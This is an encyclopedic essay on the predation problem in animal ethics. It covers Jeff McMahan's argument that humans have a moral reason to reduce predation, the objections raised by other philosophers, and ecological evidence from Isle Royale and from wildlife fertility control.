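# The predation problem: should humans end predation to reduce the suffering of wild animals?

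## What did Jeff McMahan argue, and where did the question come from?

The predation problem is the question in animal ethics of whether the suffering and early death that predators inflict on other animals give humans a moral reason to intervene. A kill can take a quarter of an hour or more. In *The Meat Eaters*, an essay published in the *New York Times* in September 2010, McMahan (2010) asked whether humans ought to end predation if they could do so with little sacrifice. Jeff McMahan is an American moral philosopher who was then at Rutgers University and later moved to Oxford. Five years later, he developed the argument in a book chapter, *The Moral Problem of Predation*. In both works, he argued that there is a moral reason to end predation, but that other considerations may outweigh it.

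Predation is one animal killing and eating another, which is narrower than eating meat. A vulture eats meat, but it feeds on animals that are already dead and harms none of them. McMahan blurs this distinction in his 2010 essay, where he writes of "carnivorism" and ends on the extinction of all carnivorous species. That would include vultures, though his argument gives no reason to include them. His 2015 chapter is more careful, and in it he considers only prey that can suffer and can have a life worth living, meaning one with more good than bad in it for the animal. His question therefore applies to a whale eating krill only if krill meet both conditions.

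McMahan's thesis is about moral reasons, which are also different from duties. A reason counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by other reasons, whereas a duty is what someone must do once all the reasons are weighed. A doctor hurrying to an emergency, for example, has a reason to stop for a motorist with a flat tyre but no duty to do so.

McMahan does not want to punish lions. A lion cannot weigh the case for and against killing a zebra, so it is not a moral agent and does no wrong when it kills. Stopping a lion from killing would not mean blaming it, just as diverting a falling boulder from a hiker's path does not mean blaming the boulder.

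### Before 2010

The idea dates back to at least 1824, when Lewis Gompertz, an early advocate of animal rights, wrote in *Moral Inquiries on the Situation of Man and of Brutes* that he would try to stop one animal from killing another, though he acknowledged this might be a mistake. He added that the extinction of carnivorous species would not necessarily be bad.

Later writers more often used the thought to argue against animal rights. In *Natural Rights* (1903), the Scottish philosopher David Ritchie argued that if animals had rights, humans would have to defend the weak ones against the strong. They might have to kill the carnivores, or cage them on a vegetarian diet until they starved. Ritchie took this to be absurd and concluded that animals have no rights. A defender of animal rights can answer this reductio ad absurdum by denying that the conclusion follows or by denying that it is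 absurd. The American philosopher Tom Regan later gave the first answer. Stephen Clark, in "The Rights of Wild Things" (1979), leaned towards the second. He thought a duty to protect prey might hold in principle even if nobody could ordinarily act on it, and that this was not necessarily absurd.

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation*, had already faced the question, posed about lions and gazelles. Singer (1973) replied that in practice people should leave wildlife alone, because interference was likelier to increase suffering than to reduce it. But he added that it would be right to interfere if people could be reasonably certain that doing so would greatly reduce killing and suffering in the long run. He supposed in passing that the method would be to eliminate lions, "perhaps by sterilization". McMahan's position has the same outline, including the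 refusal to act now.

Two later writers went further towards policy. Steve Sapontzis, in "Predation" (1984), argued that humans have an obligation to prevent predation whenever doing so would cause less suffering than it prevented. That is a stronger claim than any in McMahan's essay. The economist Tyler Cowen, in "Policing Nature" (2003), defended limited steps, such as rethinking conservation policies that favour predators.

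McMahan seems to have come to the subject without most of this literature. In a note to the 2015 chapter, he names Cowen, Martha Nussbaum and Eric Rakowski as the only philosophers he knew of who had suggested a reason to intervene, although a reader of the 2010 essay had pointed him to Sapontzis. In *Making a Difference on Behalf of Animals Living in the Wild* (Faria 2015), he said that discussions with the philosopher Oscar Horta had led him to write about wild animals. Horta is concerned with wild animal suffering in general, including suffering from hunger, disease, parasites and weather as well as predators. McMahan wrote the 2010 essay for a website in North Carolina, and the *New York Times* picked it up. He told Faria that concentrating on predation may have been a tactical mistake, since people would object less to relieving disease or starvation.

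### The argument in steps

That website was On the Human, a forum of the National Humanities Center, and the National Humanities Center's *The Meat Eaters* page carries 68 comments under the essay, many of them by philosophers. One commenter, Victor Tadros, set the argument out in numbered steps. McMahan called it a "nice summary" and corrected one small point. Slightly tidied, it runs:

1. The suffering of animals is bad for the animal that undergoes it, whatever the cause.
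2. People have a reason to prevent what is bad, if they can.
3. Many predators cause other animals to suffer.
4. One way to prevent suffering is to keep its cause from coming into existence.
5. So if people could keep new predators from coming into existence, they would have a reason to do so.
6. Other considerations may defeat that reason, among them the value of predatory species, harmful side effects and the risk to ecosystems.

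Tadros thought that few sensible people would reject the first two steps, but he doubted some of the later ones. Removing a cause prevents an effect only if nothing else produces it, and a deer that no wolf kills will still die of something, perhaps more slowly. He also thought the fifth step goes further than the earlier ones support. If wolves cause suffering, that is a reason to stop them from killing, but not necessarily a reason to eliminate them. People might alter predators to be more like vultures, or keep every species going in much smaller numbers.

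McMahan (2010) found the last suggestion helpful, and closed the discussion in *Comments on: The Meat Eaters* by granting that he might have done better to write, "less provocatively", about reducing predation. The concession barely weakens his argument, because the extinction of predators was only a means, and a gentler means to the same end would work equally well.

### From the factory farm to the tiger

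McMahan's case depends on the words "whatever the cause" in the first step. He supports them with a belief that most meat-eaters already hold, that the suffering of animals in factory farms is a moral concern. It is a concern because suffering is bad for the animal. Suffering that has another cause is also bad for the animal, so there is a reason to prevent that too. In the chapter, McMahan borrows an example from Nussbaum, who wrote that a gazelle's death after painful torture is just as bad for the gazelle whether the torturer is a tiger or a human being.

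A commenter in the National Humanities Center forum, signing as JJ, said the argument depended on this inference and thought the inference had no support. JJ held that morality concerns only agents, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because of what it does to the cruel person's character. JJ argued that a tiger has no moral character to spoil, and compared finding moral fault with its actions to talking of a moral hurricane.

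Horta answered that JJ had confused the right with the good. A famine is not morally wrong, but it is bad, and people should try to stop it. McMahan agreed, writing that suffering is not immoral but that allowing it when one could prevent it might be. This answers JJ's original objection, because the argument includes no claim that the tiger acts wrongly, and its only agents are the humans who might intervene.

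JJ could instead make a stronger claim, that only the state of human character, and never an animal's pain, gives anyone a reason to act. Tadros, discussing Kant in the same forum, described a case that tests this claim. A horse lies under a fallen tree in great pain, and the only person nearby could free it without giving anything up. No one caused the horse's pain. Tadros thinks the passer-by has a duty to help, and it is hard to deny that they have at least a reason to. Someone who holds the character view can say that walking on would show callousness. But walking past a fallen tree with no horse under it would not be callous, and the only difference between the two cases is the horse's pain.

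McMahan also appeals to ordinary sympathy. He describes an online video in which a herd of water buffalo drives off lions that are about to kill a baby, and he observes that viewers feel relief even though they know the lions are not cruel and may go hungry. This is thin evidence, since a film about a starving lion cub would make viewers sympathize with the predator. He has a greater need to explain the opposite reaction, most people's incredulity at the idea of ending predation. He argues that self-interest, religious dogma and prejudice distort common beliefs about animals, as they once distorted slave-owners' beliefs about slavery. If so, this incredulity deserves little deference, though it could still be correct.

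### How much the pain and the lost life count

The strength of the reason to prevent the suffering of prey depends on how bad that suffering is. Some people speculate that a captured animal feels little because its brain releases natural painkillers. McMahan finds evidence on both sides. Soldiers have reported noticing a grave wound only after the fighting stopped, while some survivors of animal attacks report agony and terror. He concludes that the experience varies and that, given the evolutionary function of pain, a high proportion of kills probably cause great suffering.

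McMahan also considers whether an animal's pain counts for less than a person's. Singer holds that pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad, whoever feels them. McMahan does not assume this. He grants that suffering often does more damage in a human life, because it can keep a person from great happiness or valuable work and can cause psychological harm that lasts for years. He also takes seriously the idea that the same pain might matter less in a being of lower moral status. Suppose someone can save either a human stranger who will live one more day or a stray dog that will live another month. Even if the dog would lose more by dying, it might still matter more to save the stranger, because of the kind of being the stranger is. If moral status can affect how much a death matters, perhaps it can also affect how much pain matters.

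McMahan challenges this by imagining an orphaned human infant with a genetic condition that will keep its mind at the level of a newborn's and kill it within a few months. If persons have a higher status than animals, he argues, that must be because of capacities such as self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy. The infant will never have these capacities, and its mind is less developed than that of an intelligent, sociable dog. Yet it is doubtful that the infant's pain matters less than the same pain in an adult. If low status does not make the infant's pain matter less, it should not make the dog's pain matter less either.

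A critic can insist that simply being human confers the higher status. McMahan replies that nobody, to his knowledge, has plausibly explained why it would. That is more a fair challenge than a refutation. The bigger limit is that the example counts only against discounting pain. McMahan accepts the discount for death. He thinks the reason to save a person with one day left is stronger than the reason to save the infant, even if the infant would have a few more months in complete comfort.

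McMahan counts early death as a second harm of predation, separate from the pain. He reasons that if animals' suffering matters, it is because their well-being matters, so it must also matter when death deprives them of well-being they would have had. He therefore rejects the suggestion, which he finds in the philosopher Lori Gruen, that it might be better to look for ways to lessen the pain of prey. In the forum, Paula Casal imagined sedatives in the predator's saliva. A zebra that died under sedation would still lose years of grazing. McMahan uses the same reasoning against the claim that the predator's pleasure makes up for the pain of its prey, since each meal for the lion deprives the zebra of a great many meals.

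The claim about lost life is the weaker half of the case, because it holds only if the prey would have gone on to a life worth living. Horta argued in the forum that most wild animals die soon after they begin to feel anything, and that their lives contain more suffering than well-being. McMahan said his own view was closest to Horta's, though he lacked the expertise to be confident in it. If Horta is right, an early death may be no loss to many of the animals that predators eat. In the chapter, McMahan sets aside lost life and rests his central argument on suffering alone.

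### A conditional conclusion

McMahan names two ways to end predation. Predatory species could die out gradually, preferably through sterilisation, and in his 2010 essay he imagines new plant-eating species replacing them. Or scientists could genetically alter predators so that their descendants eat plants. This is now known as herbivorisation, and in 2015 he described it as not yet technically possible. Neither method requires killing predators. He concedes that a grass-eating lion might differ so much from existing lions that the change would amount to extinction.

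With either method, the intervention must not do more harm than it prevents. In 2010 McMahan did not think that anyone could meet this condition. He wrote that people knew too little about ecosystems for any attempt to be wise, and in the forum he called acting now "a terrible idea". The most obvious danger was that prey would multiply and starve. In the meantime, he asked people to get clear about their values so that they would be ready if the science improved. In the chapter he goes further, saying that if people conclude they would have reason to use the power to intervene without doing more harm than they prevent, they have a reason now to hasten its arrival.

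In the essay, McMahan writes that there is a reason to prevent suffering in the wild "even if we are not morally required" to do so. His last sentence makes a weaker claim still, since it says only that "we have reason to desire" the extinction of carnivores, not that we have reason to bring it about. Reports of the essay often turned this into a duty to eliminate predators. BioEdge's *Kill the carnivores, says animal rights philosopher* presented it as a utilitarian's plan for the deliberate extinction of many species, though McMahan did not propose a plan.

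Still, his wording partly encouraged the misreading. That last sentence omits the condition about greater harm, which he states two sentences earlier, and in the forum he wrote more than once that people "ought" to limit predation if they could someday do it well. This conditional "ought" is a stronger claim than saying people have a reason to limit predation, but it doesn't bind anyone who can't yet meet the condition.

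McMahan is also wrongly labelled a utilitarian. Utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being that results, so they see no basic moral difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent an equal one. McMahan thinks the reason not to cause suffering is generally stronger than the reason to prevent it. That is why he says our primary duty towards animals is to stop tormenting and killing them, and why he puts closing factory farms before protecting gazelles from tigers. The reason to prevent suffering may still be strong when acting on it requires little sacrifice.

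The same asymmetry creates a problem for McMahan's own condition, which, as he states it, gives equal weight to harm caused and harm prevented. Suppose an intervention starved a thousand deer and spared a thousand others an equally bad death from wolves. If causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, the intervention was wrong. McMahan's view therefore implies that ending predation would have to prevent clearly more harm than it caused. How much more depends on how much stronger the reason not to cause harm is than the reason to prevent it, which he does not specify.

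## Do species, nature or animal rights give us reason to leave predators alone?

Most readers who commented on the essay at the *New York Times* were hostile, and McMahan later recalled that many were indignant. *Driven Nuts by “Suffering”* (2010), Wesley J. Smith's post for the religious magazine First Things, called the idea eugenics for animals and blamed an "unhealthy obsession with suffering". Smith did not object to easing suffering, but he feared people who try to abolish it by any means, however extreme, and he thought the same obsession drove the euthanasia movement. McMahan's condition that an intervention must not do more harm than it prevents already rules out such extreme measures. The philosopher David Benatar came closer to what Smith feared. He wrote in the National Humanities Center forum that there is reason to desire the extinction of all conscious animals, including humans,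 though he did not want anyone to bring it about by killing. Discussion in the forum was more careful, and the better critics raised moral objections that would hold even if an intervention went exactly as planned.

### The value of species

If the last Siberian tiger died, the world would seem poorer, even if nobody missed the tiger and the local deer were better off. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that people treat species, but not individual animals, as sacred. Something sacred in Dworkin's sense has impersonal value, meaning that it is good in itself, whether or not it is good for anyone, but having more of it is not better. Few people think it important to engineer new species of birds, but people do mind the destruction of a species that already exists. If they are right, McMahan's idea of replacing carnivores with new plant-eaters would not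 make up for the loss of the tiger, however majestic the new animals were.

In his 2010 essay, McMahan replied by questioning what a species is. Biologists usually place animals in one species if they can breed with one another. This test fails for ring species, chains of populations in which neighbouring populations can interbreed but those at the two ends cannot. McMahan also asked why the ability to produce fertile offspring should give a group special value. Donkeys can breed with one another and mules cannot, but he saw no reason to think that donkeys as a group have an impersonal value that mules lack.

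This was a weak reply, as Paula Casal showed in the forum. Ring species are rare, and things with blurred boundaries can still be valuable. Friendship is valuable even though it can be hard to tell from similar relationships. Lori Gruen suggested that the value of a species might lie in a community's way of life, which social animals learn from others of their kind and which disappears when the species dies out. She thought this might explain why killing one of the last Bengal tigers seems worse than killing a member of a common species.

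In his second reply in the forum, McMahan conceded to Gruen that a group's survival can have impersonal value even if the criteria that define the group have no moral significance. He kept this position in his 2015 chapter, where he argued that a new species can replace the value of an old one and that suffering can outweigh that value.

McMahan argues that a new species can make up for the loss of an old one. Species have been dying out since animals first appeared. If no new species ever made up for a lost one, it would have been better, impersonally, if the earliest species had all survived, even if most later ones, perhaps including humans, had never existed. McMahan finds that hard to believe. He also imagines a primate species that could exist only because a less psychologically developed reptile had died out, and he thinks the exchange would be an improvement.

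The primate example also supports Casal's argument. The primate seems an adequate replacement because it has a richer mind than the reptile, and by that measure replacing killer whales with something like sheep would be a loss. Casal wrote that hunting takes memory, planning and cooperation, while a herbivore need only chew what is in front of it. She said that new weeds do not make up for the loss of ancient baobabs, and that although many great paintings cover older ones, this is no reason to paint over the great ones now. She exaggerates the difference between hunters and grazers, since elephants and gorillas eat plants and have complex social lives. But McMahan would need replacements with lives that complex, and he does not explain how anyone would create them.

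To show that suffering can outweigh the value of a species, McMahan imagines a repellent predator that eats only people. Its few remaining members live in a remote area, where the inhabitants want to hunt them down to protect themselves and their children. The predator's extinction would not disturb the ecosystem, and nobody is offering to keep any in captivity. It is hard to believe that the inhabitants should let themselves be eaten to preserve the species.

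The example shows that a species' impersonal value is limited, but not that animal suffering outweighs it. The victims in the example are people defending their lives, and McMahan thinks that saving a person generally matters more than saving an animal. He extends the conclusion to animals by relying on the enormous number of kills and on his earlier argument that an animal's lower moral status does not make its pain matter less. He adds that the badness of suffering is harder to doubt than the badness of extinction, and easier to estimate. This is a fair point, though the badness of extinction could be hard to estimate and still matter a great deal.

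The imagined species is also rare, ugly and ecologically unimportant. Ending predation would remove a vast number of species, including some of the most admired on earth, and the whole way of life that Casal values. Losing every hunting species might be much worse than the sum of the individual losses. McMahan's argument is therefore much more convincing for a single predator that is already dying out than for all carnivorous species, whose extinction he said in 2010 that people have reason to desire.

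### Nature as the standard

Paul Falkowski, a professor of ecology and evolution at McMahan's university, thought the question was a mistake. In a *New York Times* comment that McMahan quotes in the chapter, Falkowski wrote that organisms in a food web eat one another and that this has no moral value. He concluded, "Your values are not the values of nature." The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott had made a similar claim years earlier. He wrote that, from the standpoint of ecological biology, pain and pleasure seem to have nothing to do with good and evil, and that "if nature as a whole is good, then pain and death are also ...".

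McMahan replies that ecologists can predict an intervention's effects but cannot use ecology to rank them as better or worse. Callicott had called the ideal of a painless life "biologically preposterous", and McMahan answers that one might as well call it mathematically preposterous. Falkowski's comment is also self-defeating, because if a food web has no moral value, it gives no one a reason to protect it.

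People who object to applying human values to ecology often do so themselves. Pat Duffy, a biologist in the forum, warned against applying human values to natural systems, but praised the decision to let a fire burn in Yellowstone because the new growth had revived the elk. McMahan pointed out that this was also a value judgement, which gave weight to fresh food for elk and apparently none to the animals that burned to death. He added that if even a few people had been in the forest, nobody would have let the fire burn for the sake of the elk.

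Callicott's position is stronger as a moral claim than as a biological one. Someone could hold that the health of an ecosystem is good in itself and that the pain of prey helps sustain it. McMahan tests this view with another imagined case. A visitor moves every sentient animal from a small island to another place, where they do just as well. Without them the island's ecosystem will collapse, and no person will ever go there again. A government can either return the animals in time to save the ecosystem or use the same resources to make a medicine that spares thousands of patients brief but intense pain during minor surgery. McMahan thinks it should make the medicine, even if a barren island is bad in itself.

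Most people would probably agree with him, but the patients are human. Someone who ranks people above ecosystems, and ecosystems above deer, can choose the medicine and still leave the wolves alone. That person would have to explain why a deer's pain matters so much less than a patient's, which McMahan's argument about moral status makes difficult.

The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III acknowledges the pain of prey but calls predation a "sad good". Cowen (2003) notes in *Policing Nature* that Rolston thinks people should judge predation by ecological rather than ethical standards. Rolston also argues that nobody can consistently value something while rejecting the process that made it what it is. Gazelles are fast because slower gazelles were eaten, and wolves are cunning because they hunt. The philosopher Ned Hettinger, who endorses the argument, compares rejecting predation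 to valuing the culture of the Plains tribes while rejecting their killing of buffalo.

Ty Raterman, a philosopher who considers himself an environmentalist, disagrees. In *An Environmentalist's Lament on Predation* (2008), he describes his sorrow at watching predators kill on the Serengeti. He quotes the zoologist Hans Kruuk's account of a wildebeest that took about ten minutes to die after it stopped running, while four hyenas ate it. Raterman answers Rolston with the example of a woman who becomes wiser and stronger by overcoming an addiction. Her friends can admire who she has become and still wish she had got there without the addiction. Similarly, the courage and ingenuity that bank robbers sometimes show don't oblige anyone to admire bank robbery.

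The addiction example doesn't fully answer Rolston, because the woman keeps her wisdom when she stops taking drugs, whereas a wolf that stopped hunting would lose part of what Rolston admires in it. Raterman accepts this. He values much of what lions are, but not all of it, as a parent can love a child and still wish the child took school more seriously. Ending predation would therefore mean losing something valuable. But predation kills the slow gazelle, which gains nothing if its death makes later gazelles faster.

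Hettinger also objects that anyone who opposes predation is opposing nature. Raterman agrees but sees nothing wrong with opposing nature, since people do so whenever they put screens on their windows to keep insects out. The philosopher Alexandre Erler, in *Should we rid the world of carnivores if we could?* (2010), also denies that an intervention is wrong just because it is unnatural.

The religious version of the objection is that ending predation would be playing God. McMahan first replied that the objection singles out deliberate, well-meant action. Humans are already driving many species to extinction as a side effect of getting richer, and it would be strange if God objected only when they did it to prevent suffering. His second reply was that there is no God whose role humans could usurp, which will persuade only people who already agree. His argument in the chapter is stronger because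 it starts from what believers accept. Most of them think it permissible to stop a violent crime instead of leaving the criminal for God to punish, so preventing suffering cannot in itself usurp God's role. Some believers go further, including Stephen Webb, who had written a book about God and dogs. He argued in the forum that the Bible's vision of peace among animals makes it acceptable to try to reduce violence in nature.

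Ingmar Persson offered a secular version that is harder to dismiss. He wrote in the forum that people should not act as if they were all-knowing and all-powerful, and that eliminating predators now would prevent anyone from using a gentler method discovered later. He expected this to be true at every stage of scientific progress, so he recommended proceeding piecemeal. McMahan agreed that people should be wary of irreversible steps, but argued that what counts as a small, safe step depends on how much they know. Persson's warning is a good reason for caution because human knowledge is limited, but it doesn't show that nature has any special authority.

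Raterman thinks that a world without predation would be better, but he denies that humans must therefore prevent it. One reason is that intervening takes money and usually does harm somewhere, but he considers respect for autonomy a more important reason. A parent may regret an adult son's engagement but say nothing out of respect for his autonomy. Likewise, he thinks respect for nature's autonomy, or for the individual predator's, should make people reluctant to interfere.

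This comparison is not convincing. The son chose his engagement and will bear most of its consequences, whereas the wildebeest did not choose to be attacked by hyenas. If the predator's autonomy matters, so does the prey's. Raterman shows that regretting something need not create a duty to prevent it, but McMahan never claimed otherwise. If predation is as bad as Raterman believes, that seems to be a reason to prevent it, even if respect and the burden of intervening usually outweigh that reason. This would put his position close to McMahan's.

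### Rights and self-determination

Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) argues more directly for leaving predators alone. Regan holds that many animals have a right to respectful treatment, which only moral agents can violate, so a deer killed by a wolf suffers no injustice. He concludes that humans owe it to wild animals to "let them be". He calls them "other nations" and says they are generally competent to get on with their lives. Gruen agrees, adding that paternalism is appropriate for children but not for individuals who can live in their own ways.

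McMahan thinks both writers exaggerate this competence. Prey species can survive without human help, but many of their members cannot. In some species only about 1 percent of the young reach adulthood, and a gazelle in a lion's jaws would do much better if someone intervened. This is a reply to the claim about competence, but not to Regan's claim that the lion violates no right.

Ebert and Machan (2012) argue in *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals* that Regan's claim that only moral agents can violate rights conflicts with his other moral beliefs. Suppose a small child has found a loaded gun and, without understanding what it does, is about to shoot someone. On Regan's view, the child is violating nobody's rights because the child is not a moral agent. But the child has rights, and Regan puts justice before other moral concerns. It seems to follow that people must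 not harm the child even to save the victim, which Regan himself would not accept. He could avoid this result by accepting that someone can violate a right without being to blame. But then a lion can violate a zebra's rights, which makes predation a matter of rights.

*Equality, Flourishing, and the Problem of Predation* also finds that Regan's argument fails, but uses an account of what it is for a creature to flourish to argue that there is no duty to rescue prey. Kapembwa goes further in *Predation Catch-22* (2018). By separating the rights of the prey, the predator and the would-be rescuer, he argues that animal rights theory neither requires nor permits people to intervene.

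The case for forbidding intervention is strongest when the intervention harms a living predator. A lion that starves because people keep driving it away from zebras has done nothing wrong, and it has as much right to respect as the zebras do. The case is weaker when the intervention makes predators die out gradually. In 2010, McMahan imagined adding a chemical to predators' food that would make them sterile but lengthen their lives, so that no predator died early. A rights theorist could still object to sterilising one animal for the benefit of another. The same objection would count against using fertility control on deer, unless it benefited the deer.

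In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka turn Regan's talk of nations into a political theory. They argue that wild animals form sovereign communities with a right to their territory, which humans should not colonise or take over. Humans may still give some help, much as one country may assist another after a disaster. But Donaldson and Kymlicka see predation as an ordinary part of wild animals' lives that the animals handle competently, rather than as a disaster.

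Sovereignty is a good reason to stop humans from seizing habitats but a poor reason to let wolves eat deer. States have a claim to govern themselves partly because they can protect their members, but deer that share a forest with wolves have no such protection. Horta argued in 2013 that most wild animals are in a condition closer to that of people in a failed state. Martha Nussbaum, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2022, questioned whether "the wild" exists and asked whose interests the idea serves.

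McMahan makes his own comparison with relations between states. John Stuart Mill and Michael Walzer argued that outsiders should generally let a political community settle its own disputes, since an imposed settlement would not be the community's own. McMahan accepts this for a single community, but not where one group is slaughtering another within the same borders. Staying out of Rwanda during the 1994 genocide did not respect the self-determination of the people being killed. He thinks predation resembles the second case. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since prey can seldom defend themselves and have no prospect of making peace with their predators, but this difference favours his case.

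McMahan overlooks differences between predation and genocide that count against him. The killers in Rwanda were responsible for what they did and could have stopped without starving, but neither is true of lions. Genocide is an attempt to destroy a people, while predators usually leave the prey species in existence, and under McMahan's plan the predators would disappear. Even the lack of any prospect of peace counts against him, because people who defend military intervention against genocide usually expect the rescuers to stop the killing and go home, but humans who ended predation might have to manage the herbivores indefinitely.

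The comparison still shows that letting a lion eat a zebra does not respect the zebra's self-determination. This defeats one argument for leaving predators alone, but it does not justify removing them.

Christine Korsgaard raises a different difficulty in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), which extends Immanuel Kant's ethics to animals. She holds that whatever is good must be good for someone. If so, species have no impersonal value, which removes Dworkin's objection. But anyone who defends ending predation must then say for whom it would be better, not just that the world would contain less suffering. Korsgaard is also wary of what she calls creation ethics, which means deciding what animals should exist as if one were creating the world.

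Korsgaard's question is awkward for McMahan because removing predators would change which animals are born. He writes that in a future without predation "different animals would live longer". Many of those animals would not have existed if the predators had remained, so they would not have escaped a worse life. But people can have a reason to prevent suffering even when no particular individual benefits. Suppose a couple learn that any child they conceive this month will have a painful disease, while one conceived next month will not. If they wait, a different child will be born, yet it is hard to deny that they have a reason to do so. Some animals would also benefit even by Korsgaard's standard, since a zebra alive today is better off if the lion that would have killed it is never born.

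## Would prey animals suffer less without predators?

Whether ending predation would meet McMahan's condition about greater harm depends on how prey would live and die without predators. Many critics predict that herbivores would multiply until food ran short and then die of hunger and disease, more slowly and in greater numbers than before. Paula Casal made this argument in the National Humanities Center forum, calling predators "nature's unintentional mercy killers". McMahan calls this argument the counterproductivity objection and considers it strong at present.

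Suppose a species has a stable population of 1,000 breeding females, each of which has 10 young and then dies. On average, two of each female's young must survive to breed, one to replace her and one to replace a male. Of the 10,000 young, 2,000 therefore survive and 8,000 die early, whatever kills them. If predators disappear and the population grows to 2,000 females because there is enough food, 16,000 young die early in each generation once the population is stable again. If predators disappear but people use fertility control to hold the population at 1,000 females with 2.5 young each, 500 die early.

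| | Breeding females | Young per female | Survive to breed | Die early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With predators | 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Without predators | 2,000 | 10 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Without predators, with fertility control | 1,000 | 2.5 | 2,000 | 500 |

In any stable population of this kind, if *N* females have *b* young each, *N* × (*b* − 2) young die early in every generation. This holds with or without predators. Removing predators changes how animals die, and if the population then grows, more animals die early. Reducing births lowers the number of early deaths.

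If predators killed all 8,000 young in the first case, removing the predators would make the deaths less bad in total only if the 16,000 deaths in the second case were, on average, less than half as bad as those in the first. The example leaves out some benefits, since adults might live longer and with less fear. It also assumes that the population would grow. David Olivier pointed out in the forum that wolves, tigers and elephants have no predators of their own, yet their numbers don't explode. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only predators can limit a population, but unless those species have very few young, something else must be killing the surplus.

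### Wolves and moose on Isle Royale

Isle Royale, an island national park in Lake Superior, is the closest thing to a test of this question. Wolves are the only predators of moose there, researchers have counted both since 1958, and the wolves have twice become scarce for reasons unrelated to their food supply.

The first time, people accidentally brought a dog virus to the island, and the wolf population crashed in 1980. With few wolves, moose lived longer and had more calves. Their numbers nearly tripled to almost 2,400 by 1996, according to the Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project's *An Overview of the Study*. Then a food shortage, an outbreak of ticks and the harshest winter in over a century struck together. *Wolf-moose interaction on Isle Royale* (Peterson, 1999) found that 80 percent of the moose died, mainly of starvation. Wolves kill about one moose in ten in a typical year, not counting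 young calves, so they would take about 19 years to kill that many moose, about 1,900, from a herd of 1,000.

Inbreeding caused the wolves' second decline. Michigan Public's *Wolf population on Isle Royale drops to 3* (2015) reported three remaining wolves and 1,250 moose, whose numbers were growing by 22 percent a year. The National Park Service brought in 19 wolves in 2018 and 2019, when the moose population peaked at about 2,000. By early 2024 there were 30 wolves and 840 moose. In the newest annual report, *Ecological Studies of Wolves on Isle Royale 2025-2026*, Hoy, Peterson and Vucetich (2026) estimated 37 wolves and 524 moose. Wolves had killed 24 percent of the moose in a year, compared with a long-term average of 10 percent. For the first time in 68 years, the researchers saw no calves during their winter count, and Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High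 as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026) reports that wolves are the likely reason.

Michigan Tech's *Wolf Population Stabilizes, Moose Decline Slows* (2024) reports, based on examinations of more than 170 dead moose, that malnutrition was an important cause of death from 2019 to 2022, because the herd had grown too large for its food while wolves were scarce. In 2023 wolves again became the main killers of adult moose.

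The moose multiplied and then starved, as the counterproductivity objection predicts, but this does not show that they are better off with wolves. The Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project's *The Population Biology of Isle Royale Wolves and Moose* finds that for every extra one percent of the herd that wolves kill, the herd's growth rate falls by about one percentage point. This means that most of the moose killed by wolves would not have died soon anyway, contrary to what people often say about predators' prey. Wolves also do not keep the herd steady, despite Pat Duffy's claim in the forum. They tend to kill a larger share of the moose when moose are scarce, which further reduces a shrinking herd.

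McMahan discussed the island in his 2015 chapter, before the Park Service acted. Three ecologists had argued in the *New York Times* for bringing in wolves to keep the ecosystem healthy, and McMahan noticed that they never mentioned the suffering of the moose. He conceded that moose might suffer more without wolves, in which case the counterproductivity objection would favour keeping predators. He proposed sterilising some of the moose instead. Yet he ended the chapter by saying that on the island there is already "a strong moral reason" to choose whatever reduces predation. His concession undermines this claim unless people can control the moose's fertility.

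### Fertility control and evolution

In 2015 McMahan expected that people would eventually be able to sterilise wild herbivores chemically, painlessly and selectively. The methods in use in 2025 and 2026 fall well short of that. For large mammals, wildlife managers mainly use two vaccines. One, PZP, makes a female produce antibodies that stop sperm from attaching to her eggs. The other, GonaCon, blocks a hormone she needs to ovulate. Someone has to inject each animal by hand or with a dart, and most animals need further doses.

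Contraception can work in a small herd that people know well. The Park Service began darting wild mares with the contraceptive PZP on Assateague Island, off Maryland, in 1994, and the herd fell from a peak of about 175 horses to fewer than 100. Jay Kirkpatrick and Allison Turner reported in 2007 that mares treated for at least three years died at about 20 on average, while untreated mares died at about 6. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a mare that died young could not have had three years of treatment. But mares plausibly live longer when they don't bear and nurse a foal nearly every year.

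Baits could reach more animals than darts. Contraceptive baits for rats are sold in the United States, and New York City passed a law in 2024 requiring a trial of them. British government scientists are developing one for grey squirrels, with a feeder designed to keep other species out. None of these projects would control births across a whole ecosystem. The animals that have the most young, such as fish and frogs, are among the hardest to treat one by one.

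Even a method that worked might stop working. A forum commenter, closetpuritan, imagined a genetic change that made female deer stop breeding after two fawns. Any doe with a mutation that removed the limit would leave more offspring, and her descendants would soon outnumber the rest. Contraceptive vaccines have a similar problem because females whose immune systems barely respond to them will have most of the young.

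Gerardo Camilo, another commenter, argued that predation itself would return. He used the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which the biologist John Maynard Smith helped to develop. Such a strategy is a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once nearly every animal in a population follows it. Let *E*(*A*, *B*) be the reproductive success of an animal that follows strategy *A* among animals that follow *B*. Then *A* is stable if, for every alternative *B*, either *E*(*A*, *A*) is greater than *E*(*B*, *A*), or the two are equal and *E*(*A*, *B*) is greater than *E*(*B*, *B*). Eating only plants would be stable if a rare meat-eater among plant-eaters always left fewer offspring than they did.

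Camilo thought that removing predators would leave more suffering. In a world without predators, carcasses would lie everywhere. In a famine, most herbivores would ignore them and starve, but one that ate some of the meat might survive to breed. Its descendants would have no predators and no competitors for meat, and some would eventually start to hunt.

The first part of this story produces scavengers, which harm nothing, and they would have to change in many more ways before they hunted. Camilo doesn't estimate how long that would take. If it took a million years, ending predation could still spare animals in the meantime. Omnivores that already kill sometimes, such as bears and pigs, are a more immediate problem, and a plan to end predation would have to deal with them too.

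McMahan replied that whether a strategy is stable depends on the environment, so people who controlled the environment could decide which strategies were stable. They could make further genetic changes, keep new predators out or provide more food. He thought that anyone able to remove predators without disaster could also do this. He is right in theory, but people would have to keep holding back natural selection for as long as the animals existed, even after they had finished removing the predators. If people lost interest or their civilization collapsed, the animals would face the famines that the objection predicts.

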